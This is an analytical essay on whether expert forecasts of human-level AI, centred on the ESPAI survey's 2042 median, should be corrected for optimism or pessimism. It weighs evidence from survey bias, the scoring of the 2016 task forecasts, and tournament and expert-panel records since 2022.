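AI Impacts called the comparison rough, and its wording varies. In a short summary, it says the surveys are "roughly a decade later" than the statements, then "roughly 0-2 decade later", and concludes that the bias in statements is probably less than a decade. Its overview, *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), gives "less than a decade" for recording bias and "around two decades" for selection bias, but later says selection moves median estimates earlier by "less than a few decades". The looser phrase may be meant to cover the gap between AI researchers and outsiders as well as the gap within the field.

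### Predicting AI in time for oneself

Wishful thinking is another possible source of early dates. The Maes-Garreau law holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before their own deaths, a theory Armstrong and Sotala rejected for AI forecasts. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed the law after hearing about a survey by Pattie Maes, who had collected public predictions of when people would upload their minds into computers. She plotted each predicted date against the year the forecaster would turn 70, and the two reportedly matched. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

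If the law held for human-level AI, older forecasters would give much shorter horizons. A 30-year-old would put AI about 40 years away and a 60-year-old about ten. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation between age and horizon (−0.017). AI Impacts took this as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence AI forecasts in general, though it suggested that the law might still hold for uploading, which would save the forecaster from death more directly than human-level AI would. The inference is reasonable for fear of death but weaker for other wishes, since a researcher of any age may want her own project to succeed soon.

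### What carries over to a survey of conference authors

The recording bias barely applies to ESPAI. AI Impacts measured this bias by comparing public statements against surveys, so its correction of up to a decade is no reason to move the 2042 date. The correction applies to collections of public statements, including the famous predictions of the 1960s.

The two-decade figure for selection does not transfer directly either. It describes how far AGI researchers differ from other AI researchers, and ESPAI invites authors from general AI conferences, who are closer to the second group. Adding 18 years would move the date from 2042 to 2060, but it would correct conference authors for a bias that AI Impacts attributed to AGI researchers. The relevant gap is between AI researchers and people outside the field. In the database that gap is 50 years, which would move the date from 2042 to 2092,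 but this estimate is based on six outsiders. AI Impacts also mentions a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which computer scientists and other academics held fairly similar views.

More recent evidence suggests that whether AI experts seem optimistic depends on which outsiders they are compared with. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared AI experts with the public and with superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments and are usually not AI specialists. All three groups forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' date was therefore seven years earlier than the public's but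 two years later than the superforecasters'. This is only one short-range question about software, but it is some evidence against the view that AI experts are optimists and everyone else is neutral.

Selection may also have weakened as the field grew. In the 1960s, few people would have chosen a career in AI without high hopes for it. AI Impacts found that all six of the statements in its database from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. By 2023, surveyors could invite about 20,000 recent authors, many of whom may have joined the field for the salary or the mathematics. Only 7.6% of that year's respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. People who have hardly considered the question probably didn't choose their careers because of it, though general enthusiasm for technology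 could still have drawn them to the field.

### Who answers the invitation

Surveys also have a selection problem, because sceptics may decline to take part. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, quote a refusal from Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had compared AI to alchemy in 1965. He told them that discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email. Only three answered. All three expected HLMI earlier than the average of their group, the opposite of what we would expect if sceptics were less likely to respond, but the 25 who still did not reply may well include the firmest sceptics.

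A difference in response rates can greatly change a survey's combined forecast. The earlier example averaged two views, an even chance of HLMI within 10 years and an even chance within 100, and the combined curve reached 50% after 26 years. If the invited researchers are split evenly between these views, but those with the shorter timeline are twice as likely to respond, the curve reaches 50% after 17 years.

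Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias in the 2023 ESPAI. Using public information, they compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the people invited overall, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant connection with views about HLMI. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on the forecast date, although each comparison involved only about 200 people.

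Region was the exception, as respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up about 39% of respondents to the HLMI question whose region is known. If their response rate was also 84% of the overall rate, they made up about 46% of the invited researchers. Weighting their answers to match that share would move the headline date earlier by less than a year (roughly 0.07 × 11 years).

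Grace and colleagues found no evidence of strong participation bias, but their comparison could only detect bias related to age, sex, region or career. It could not distinguish an optimist from a pessimist with the same job and number of citations. The vague invitation probably protected better against bias, because it gave most recipients little reason to accept or refuse based on their timelines. This protection was imperfect because the emails linked to earlier, well-publicized rounds of the survey. People who started the survey rarely skipped a question because of its content, since on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

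Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, a complete sample would have given a date earlier than 2042. Whether to correct for their absence would then depend on whether the people closest to the work are better informed or just more hopeful, which is also unsettled in the case of AGI researchers and their colleagues.

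## The case for leaving the dates alone: the 2016 survey scored

The arguments for a later date rely on a bias inferred from predictions made decades ago or from the kind of people who become forecasters. The ESPAI allows a more direct test, because in 2016 its respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. The respondents were conference authors, like the people whose answers produced the 2042 date. If their task forecasts were generally too early or too late, the size of that error would be a natural basis for correcting the 2042 date. The first published scoring found almost no general error, and it is the main evidence for leaving the date unchanged.

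### Thirty-two tasks and one judge

The tasks ranged from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. AI Impacts showed each respondent four of them at random and, as with HLMI, asked half the sample for years and half for probabilities. With 352 respondents, each task got at most about 22 answers in each format, so the medians are uncertain.

Patrick Levermore, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts in February 2023. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, used only the answers given in years. The other half of the sample had given probabilities for 2026 and later, and none of those dates had arrived. For each task he compared the median respondent's 10%, 50% and 90% dates with his own judgement of whether AI had publicly done it. A selection shows the range of outcomes:

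| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | Yes |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | Yes |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 3, 5, 10 | Yes |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 3, 10, 20 | Yes |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 5, 10, 20 | Yes |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | No |
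| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | No |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 2, 5, 10 | No |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2, 5.5, 10 | No |
| Assemble any Lego set | 5, 10, 15 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 15, 35, 55 | No |

He counted ten tasks as met. Five are in the table, and the other five were sorting very long lists, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, turning a video of a scene into a realistic view from another angle, and explaining a game-playing program's moves. He estimated from the medians that the respondents had expected about nine. Progress in writing text and code had been faster than they expected, while progress in games and robotics had been slower.

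The survey had asked when each task would be "feasible" with up to a year's work, but nobody can observe feasibility directly. Levermore reasoned that anything done by February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey, must have been feasible a year earlier, so he compared his count with the forecasts for 5.5 years. His count still misses tasks that a laboratory could have done but never tried.

Angry Birds may be one of these. The respondents gave it a 90% chance within six years. In a reply to readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, Levermore attributed the failure mostly to a lack of serious attempts. He tentatively guessed that laboratories making a real effort for a year would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of four unmet tasks: Angry Birds, laundry, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and learning Go from as few games as a human champion plays. By the survey's own definition, the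 respondents may therefore have been less optimistic about games and robots than the table suggests.

Other judgements rested on thin evidence. Levermore marked translation as unmet partly because three bilingual friends thought they were still better at it than AI. For essays, he relied partly on a teacher who had given two ChatGPT essays no more than 9 out of 20. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected to counting the Python task. He argued that under the survey's wording, the system should get only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, whereas language models learn from large amounts of existing code. Levermore thought the restriction applied to what the system receives when it is used, not to its training. He put a 90% range of 7 to 15 on his count of ten.

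### The Brier scores

Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the task was met and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

He then tested whether the respondents would have scored better if every horizon had been longer or shorter by the same factor. An optimism correction makes this kind of adjustment. If stretching the horizons had improved the score, there would be a case for stretching the horizon of the HLMI forecast too.

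Levermore first gave the actual forecasts a score of 0.19. Two days after publishing that result, he changed his mind about two tasks and raised the score to 0.21, but AI Impacts' blog still has the original version. The last column below uses a finer method than his to derive probabilities from the medians. The text after the table explains this method.

| Horizons | First version | Revised version | Finer probabilities |
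|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As forecast | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Where the table shows two figures, Levermore's summary and main text differ. In both versions, every shift makes the forecasts worse. He concluded that readers should put slightly more trust in the survey's unresolved forecasts, and slightly less in estimates that are more than 1.5 times nearer or further away.

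Part of this pattern comes from a rounding rule. The median respondent gave the essay task a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within seven. A straight line between those points gives 38% at 5.5 years, but Levermore rounded down to the last stated probability, 10%. He did this for every task and rounded anything below 10% up to 10%, which left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one, poker, at 90%. He acknowledged that this made the respondents look more conservative than they were.

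The rule also makes the score insensitive to most of the late tasks. Angry Birds, StarCraft, laundry and the 20-minute Atari task all fall in the 50% group, so each adds 0.25 to the total whether or not AI has done it. Almost all the possible variation in the score comes from the 24 tasks at 10%. AI had done six of those early, and these six account for about 70% of the total penalty.

A single judgement in that group affects the score a good deal. Levermore revised it from 0.19 to 0.21 after a comment by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist who was grading the same survey. Alexander pointed out that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the champions, and that ChatGPT could explain moves in a game. Levermore changed StarCraft to unmet and explanation to met, which left his count at ten. The StarCraft change had no effect on the score,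 and the explanation change raised it by 0.025.

Alexander later argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write essays of the standard required by the essay task. Levermore agreed, but he didn't change his table because Bing came out after his cut-off. Counting the essay task would raise the number of tasks met to 11 and the score to 0.24, while reversing the Python judgement would lower the score to 0.19. Changing the result for either task moves the score about as much as shortening every horizon by a factor of 1.2.

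The scores in the last column of the table use straight lines between the stated points and a 95% chance for tasks past their 90% date. The actual forecasts still score best, but only slightly, at 0.216 against 0.218 for horizons 1.2 times longer and about 0.224 for horizons 1.2 times shorter. Only the larger shifts make a noticeable difference. Even Levermore's own rule, applied to his published table, gives the four shifted versions scores between 0.23 and 0.25, lower than most of those he reported. So there is still evidence against a correction of 1.5, but almost none against a correction of 1.2.

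A score of 0.21 is also not very impressive. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 29% chance, and so expected the same total as the respondents, would have scored about 0.215. Levermore thought the respondents had shown some skill in picking which areas would progress fastest, because randomly reassigning their forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But he tried only one random assignment, and the average over all of them, under his rounding rule, is about 0.27. The respondents beat that average but did no better than the uniform forecast. They did get the overall number of tasks right, which is what matters for a correction applied to every date at once.

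### How large a bias could go unnoticed

The overall number is a weak test, though. Levermore estimated the expected count at 9.35 tasks by sorting the tasks into groups with probabilities from 5% to 90%. If the tasks were independent, the variance of the count would be the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all 32 tasks, or about 4.9, and the standard deviation would be about 2.2. Even with unbiased forecasts, the count could easily have been 7 or 12.

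The straight-line probabilities show what different biases would have produced by the same date:

| True correction factor | Tasks expected by Levermore's cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (optimistic) | 5 |
| 1.2 | 7 |
| 1 (no bias) | 9 |
| 0.83 | 12 |
| 0.67 (pessimistic) | 15 |

The observed count of ten is within one and a half standard deviations of both seven and 12. The test could not reliably distinguish a true factor of 1.2 or 0.83 from no bias. The first would move the 2042 date to about 2046, and the second would move it to 2039. The test is better at detecting a factor of 1.5 in either direction, since five and 15 are both more than two standard deviations from ten.

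But the tasks are not independent. ChatGPT alone met five of them, according to the judges whose rulings Alexander used. If general progress in language models had come two years later, several tasks would have gone unmet together. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of tasks would double the standard deviation to about 4.4. Five and 15 would then be only a little more than one standard deviation away, and the count would no longer rule out even the larger biases.

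The judgements are also uncertain. The factor that best fits a count of ten is 0.94, which would move 2042 to 2041. At the ends of Levermore's range, seven tasks would imply a factor of about 1.2 and a date of 2045, while 15 would imply a factor of about 0.7 and a date of 2036. The result also depends on how one treats "feasible". Someone who ignored the extra year and compared the ten tasks with the forecasts for the full 6.5 years would find that the respondents had expected nearly 12, which would make them slightly optimistic instead of slightly pessimistic. The best factor would then be 1.1 and the corrected date 2044.

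None of this is evidence of a bias. The best estimate is still close to 1 on either reading, so this record gives no reason to choose a single factor far from 1. But the average combines errors in opposite directions. Of the 24 tasks that Levermore rounded to 10%, the straight-line probabilities imply that about four should have been met, and six were. Of the seven he rounded to 50%, about four should have been met, and three were. Such errors might call for separate corrections even if they cancel out on average.

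### Early, late and on time

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023, Alexander dated each achievement as well as he could and compared that date with the year by which the median respondent had given it a 50% chance. He counted six tasks that came earlier than forecast and six that came later or were overdue, "showing no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism". Poker (2019) and the history essay (2023) were achieved in exactly the year forecast. He found that the respondents had been wrong only once at the 90% level, about Angry Birds.

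The dates in his table give a slightly different count, with the same six tasks early but eight late. AI had not done five of the eight (phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task and laundry) although their predicted dates had passed, and the other three came six months to a year late. He may have counted some of the near misses as on time.

The numbers of early and late tasks depend on how many tasks had dates in the near future, so equal numbers don't by themselves show a lack of bias. A survey of only distant tasks, for example, could have produced early arrivals by 2023 but no late ones. For this list, the straight-line probabilities imply that unbiased forecasters would have had about five early tasks and five or six late ones by mid-2023. The actual counts of six and eight are close enough to that.

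The single miss at 90% was out of only three tasks that had passed their 90% dates by June 2023: poker, grouping images and Angry Birds. One failure in three is a poor result for forecasts that should fail one time in ten, but three cases are far too few to show overconfidence.

### Alexander's doubts

Alexander wrote that he "would be in awe of these people, if not for the second survey". In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked a new sample about the same 32 tasks. About 6% of these respondents had also taken part in 2016. Nine tasks came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming that early.

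AI had already reached several of the milestones when the respondents answered. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series champion, but the 2022 respondents put that milestone in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done, so Alexander looked at the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey. The median forecasts for them were between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks also correlated only weakly, at 0.1 to 0.2, with what actually happened.

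The score of nine to nothing overstates the respondents' failure. The earliest 50% date in the 2022 survey was 2024, again for Angry Birds, so no task could have been late when Alexander wrote in 2023. Any task AI had achieved by then would count as early and make the respondents look pessimistic. They were still wrong to predict future dates for things that had already happened, and to give such low probabilities to things that were a few months away.

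The 2016 result may have been luck. Alexander suspected that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current year, much like forecasters who always put AI 20 years away. Someone who always answered "seven years" for a task that AI did in 2023 would have been exactly right in 2016 but six years too late in 2022. To test this, he compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If respondents had fixed dates in mind, they would have named the same years both times, whereas repeating the same number of years would have made their dates six years later. The median task's date moved three years later, halfway between the two.

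That halfway result is ambiguous, since respondents who had seen slow progress on a task between 2016 and 2022 would have had good reason to forecast a later date for it. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with real insight on both occasions. Alexander also pointed out in his comments to Levermore that the difference can't be explained by progress being predictable until mid-2022 and unpredictable afterwards, because ChatGPT accounted for part of the 2016 survey's success. If that success was luck, a correction factor near 1 describes one group of forecasts at one moment, and the group who gave the 2042 date could easily have a different one.

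### The ten-year answers fall due

Half of the 2016 sample estimated the probability that AI could do each task within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Nobody appears to have published a scoring of their answers. The median probabilities listed by AI Impacts add up to an expected 12.9 tasks by that date. The other half named years instead, and their answers imply between 18 and 19 tasks by the same date, so the two halves can't both be unbiased.

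If Levermore's judgements stand, his ten tasks and the essay already bring the count to 11. Matching the lower forecast needs only two more tasks that became feasible between early 2023 and mid-2026, and matching the higher one needs seven or eight. Strictly, a final judgement has to wait until mid-2027, because a task counts as feasible by mid-2026 if a laboratory starting then could do it in less than a year.

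The tally below is new and unofficial. It covers six tasks, and takes its dates of achievement from Alexander where he gives one:

| Task | 50% date | Chance given for 2026 | Achieved | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | 2019 | 1 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | 2023 | 1 |
| Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 50% | 2021 | 0.5 |
| Explaining a program's moves in a game | 2026 | 30% | 2022 | 0.6 |
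| Putnam contest | 2051 | 5% | Not by February 2023 | At most 0.29 if met by 2026 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 5% | Disputed in 2026 | At most 0.2 if met by 2026 |

The two mathematical tasks matter most, because the respondents thought them so unlikely. The theorem task requires a system to routinely find and prove, without help, results that top journals would publish. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisits its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the middle of the year AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and the author decided that the prediction had failed, but then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous. Even one accepted paper would not show that a system could produce such results routinely.

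Putnam is an easier standard, since its problems have known solutions and its entrants are students. Levermore ruled in early 2023 that AI had not met it, but AI was proving new theorems by 2026 and may well have met it since. If so, a task that the median respondent expected to take 35 years took ten at most. These two cases would be strong evidence of pessimism about mathematics. An average of the factors in the table would be biased towards early arrivals, though, since four of the six tasks are included because AI has already achieved them.

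The forecasts for some tasks may turn out to be just as wrong in the other direction. The 90% dates for phone banking, StarCraft, the 20-minute Atari task and laundry all fell in 2026. For laundry, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) offers some indirect evidence, since it still lists household tasks among those at which people outperform robots. But it doesn't cover folding clothes at the speed of a shop employee, and it assumes a human score of 100%, so it can't show whether the milestone has been met.

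A full scoring in 2027 would be much more informative than Levermore's, because 15 of the 32 tasks had a 50% date of exactly ten years. If the forecasts were unbiased, seven or eight of these tasks should be feasible within the ten years, and Levermore had already counted six by February 2023. The other nine include reading a text aloud as well as a voice actor, assembling Lego, running a five-kilometre race and writing a song that passes for one of Taylor Swift's. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents still saw at least an even chance that AI could write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's by 2028. If more than two or three of the nine had become feasible by mid-2026, the 2016 respondents were somewhat pessimistic about these 15 tasks, which would weaken the case for leaving the dates alone and favour earlier ones.

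### An argument against correcting at all

Alexander advised against adjusting forecasts for a reason other than the 2016 score. He reviewed the surveys, a forecasting website and a model based on computing power, and thought they had all performed badly. But he argued that people who learn that forecasts are unreliable tend to use the uncertainty only to support what they already expect. Those who expect AI to arrive late say that experts fall for hype, and those who expect it soon say that experts cling to the status quo.

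He also thought that many forecasters had already tried to allow for their biases, so anyone who shifted the result would be replacing hundreds of people's judgements about the likely errors with a single guess. He preferred to keep the range of the combined forecasts, which in 2023 was 10 to 40 years, with room for error on both sides.

This is a good argument against adjusting 2042 because of a general impression that experts are excitable or timid. It has less force against a factor measured from a record, which is meant to replace such impressions. It is also doubtful that ESPAI respondents have already corrected themselves, since few in 2023 said that they had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI. A measured factor would still have to be precise enough to improve on the uncorrected date. The 2016 tasks give a factor of about 0.94 or 1.1, depending on how one reads "feasible",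 and those two values are further apart than either is from 1.

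## The case for moving the dates earlier: forecasts made since 2022

The 2016 respondents were about right on average, but forecasters since 2022 have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Their record is the main reason to move the 2042 date earlier. These forecasters worked in conditions much more like those of the latest ESPAI respondents than the founders of AI did, and some had an incentive to be accurate.

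### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and the developments that might lead to them. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI risk with the institute, the participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Unlike ESPAI respondents, participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning, revised their forecasts and earned rewards for accuracy and good arguments.

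By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI then achieved on four tests:

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
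| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the contest's president confirming that this was a gold-medal score. In 2022, the median domain expert had expected AI to win gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI took about three years instead of eight or 13, which gives correction factors of 0.38 for the experts and 0.23 for the superforecasters. Applying these to the latest ESPAI horizon would move the date from 2042 to 2031 with the experts' factor, or to 2028 with the superforecasters'.

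Participants overestimated progress on climate questions, so their underestimates of AI don't seem to come from a general habit of expecting slow progress. The median domain expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Some forecasters may have underestimated AI progress partly because they were already correcting for optimism. Hadshar lists the field's poor forecasting record among the arguments against advanced AI arriving soon. Anyone who predicted slower progress because the forecasts of the 1960s had been too optimistic did so just before AI beat expectations.

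Tournament participants also had recent evidence that forecasts could underestimate AI progress. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best MATH score for June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best model reached about 50%. That result came out as the tournament was starting, and some teams argued that progress had recently been faster than predicted, but the group as a whole still gave low odds to the MATH score that followed.

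### How surprising the results were

The 24.6% is an average of four separate figures, one for each result, and not the chance the experts gave to all four happening. It is easiest to interpret if each figure is the chance they gave to a result at least as good as the one that occurred. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's figures should then spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average 50%, because she is as likely to be surprised by a high score as by a low one. An average well below 50% means that AI kept doing better than she expected.

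With only four questions, an unbiased forecaster could get a low average by bad luck. If the questions are independent, the chance that her four figures add up to *s* or less is *s*⁴/24, for *s* up to 1. The domain experts' figures add up to 0.985, which gives a chance of about 4%. The superforecasters' add up to 0.389, which gives about 0.1%. On this calculation, the evidence of bias is strong for the superforecasters and moderate for the domain experts.

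The Olympiad question probably shouldn't count in full, though, because it could be scored by now only if AI succeeded early. If AI had failed to win gold by 2025, the question would still be open. A benchmark has a best score on any date, so it can be scored whether that result is high or low. With the three benchmarks alone, the domain experts' average rises to 30%, and an unbiased forecaster would do that badly about 12% of the time. The superforecasters' average is 12%, and an unbiased forecaster would still do that badly less than 1% of the time.

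Even these figures assume that the three benchmarks are independent, but the same language models took all three tests. If a single advance had determined all three results, the domain experts would have been surprised only once, by an amount that should surprise unbiased forecasters about 30% of the time. The truth is somewhere between these cases. This matters for correcting ESPAI because its respondents resemble the domain experts more than the superforecasters, and luck could explain the domain experts' error more easily than the superforecasters' error.

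### Milestones dated in 2022 and 2023

ESPAI respondents also expected AI to master some tasks later than it did. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, and in 2023 they moved that date to 2025. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours judges in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its review of expert forecasts, that AI could perhaps already do this in 2023 and definitely could by 2024.

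If Alexander's dates are right, AI reached at least two of the milestones in 2021, before the 2022 survey: writing simple Python code and sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes. The respondents expected the second in 2025. These mistakes suggest that many respondents weren't following progress outside their own specialities. That is a different error from misjudging how fast the field will move, and a correction factor can't describe it, because the actual wait from the survey to the milestone was negative.

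Respondents to the 2023 survey had time to take ChatGPT into account. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, while 11 moved later. On average, the forecasts moved only one year earlier.

They still thought the hardest mathematics was decades away. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives their forecasts as 22 years for proving theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar reward. People already dispute whether AI has met the theorem milestone. If AI turns out to have met either milestone by the end of 2026, about three years after the survey, the factor would be at most 0.14 for the theorems or 0.11 for the long-standing problem.

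It is too early to take a fair average over the 2023 milestones, because many of their forecast dates are still ahead. For example, respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning a language model without help.

### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Their forecasts show whether experts were still too pessimistic after three years of rapid progress.

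The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a survey round held in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the difficult programming problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

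However, the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the question was asked, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems. A system with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about one time in 20, and the forecast was about the best result from any system, which makes a lucky high score more likely. GPT-5.2 was clearly better than the models before it, but solving about three more problems than the experts forecast doesn't show that it was five years ahead of schedule.

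A spring 2026 survey question used a better measure, the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures length by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Most of the growth that the experts had expected over eight months had come in under three weeks. The record is still below the forecast, but any further progress before the end of December would probably make the forecast too low.

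Several of the forecasts since 2022 named a date for an event that has now happened:

| Event | Forecasters | Made | Date forecast | Reached | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | Domain experts | 2022 | 2030 | 2025 | 0.38 |
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters | 2022 | 2035 | 2025 | 0.23 |
| Simple Python code | ESPAI respondents | 2022 | 2027 | 2024 at the latest | At most 0.4 |
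| Simple Python code | ESPAI respondents | 2023 | 2025 | 2024 at the latest | At most 0.5 |
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | LEAP experts | 2025 | End of 2030 | Within months | About 0.05 or less |

One could use this table to argue for a date earlier than 2042. Every factor is 0.5 or less, and even 0.5 would move 2042 to 2033. But the table contains only events that have already happened, which favours early arrivals. A single factor can also mislead badly. The factor of 0.05 in the last row would have put HLMI in late 2025 if applied to the latest ESPAI horizon.

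### The revision test

Researchers can look for bias in forecasts before HLMI arrives by checking how forecasters revise their dates. Suppose a forecaster currently expects HLMI in 2040 and knows that next year's news will probably persuade her to say 2037. Then she already has a reason to give a date earlier than 2040. If she uses what she knows properly, her expected date now, *D*₁, should equal the average of her expected date after the news, *D*₂, over everything she might learn. Her revisions can be large, but they should average zero, and nobody should be able to predict their direction.

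The ESPAI date for HLMI has moved earlier in every later round:

| Between rounds | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | 1 year earlier | 28 years later |
| 2022 and 2023 | 13 years earlier | 48 years earlier |
| 2023 and 2024 | 5 years earlier | 18 years earlier |

The HLMI column looks worse for the respondents once we consider that an unbiased date should tend to move later as long as HLMI hasn't arrived. The rule holds only for an average over all outcomes, including HLMI arriving before the next survey. For example, if the chance of arrival is the same every year and the average wait is 20 years, each year without HLMI moves the expected date one year later, and the small chance of arrival during that year balances the move.

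ESPAI also publishes medians, but the rule strictly holds only for averages. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to 2030 and a 40% chance to 2100, so her median is 2030. When she learns the truth, she either stays at 2030 or moves 70 years later. Her average revision is therefore 28 years later, even though she is unbiased. Because ESPAI publishes medians and survey curves for HLMI have a long tail of late dates, we would expect unbiased respondents' dates to drift later. Instead, the HLMI date has come 19 years closer.

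One could turn this into a correction by extrapolating the revisions. Between the summer of 2016 and December 2024, the forecast date moved earlier by about 2.3 years per year. If that continued, the forecast date would match the current date in about 2030. Since the summer of 2022, the rate has been about 7.5 years per year, which would make the two match at the start of 2027. The result therefore depends on which survey round the extrapolation starts from, and there is no particular reason to expect either rate to continue.

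### One large surprise

With only three revisions, all three would go earlier one time in eight even if each were equally likely to go either way. The first was only a year or so, too small to mean much in surveys of a few hundred people. The other two may share a cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the 2022 survey, and 13 of the 19 years of revision came between that survey and the next. An unbiased forecaster can make a large revision in response to major news. The further five years in 2024 could be a response to new progress or a late response to the same surprise. A late response would be a bias, since respondents could have made the whole adjustment in 2023, but the bias would end once they had caught up.

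The full-automation column weakens the case too. Between 2016 and 2022 that date moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date barely changed, although the two questions describe almost the same thing. Most of the milestone dates also moved later. Someone who ran the revision test in 2022 would have found later dates on most questions and had no reason to predict the shift to earlier dates that followed.

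The rule is about one person who learns more, but different people answered each survey. However, the venues added in 2023 can't explain much of the 13-year move, since their authors held much the same opinions as authors from the other venues.

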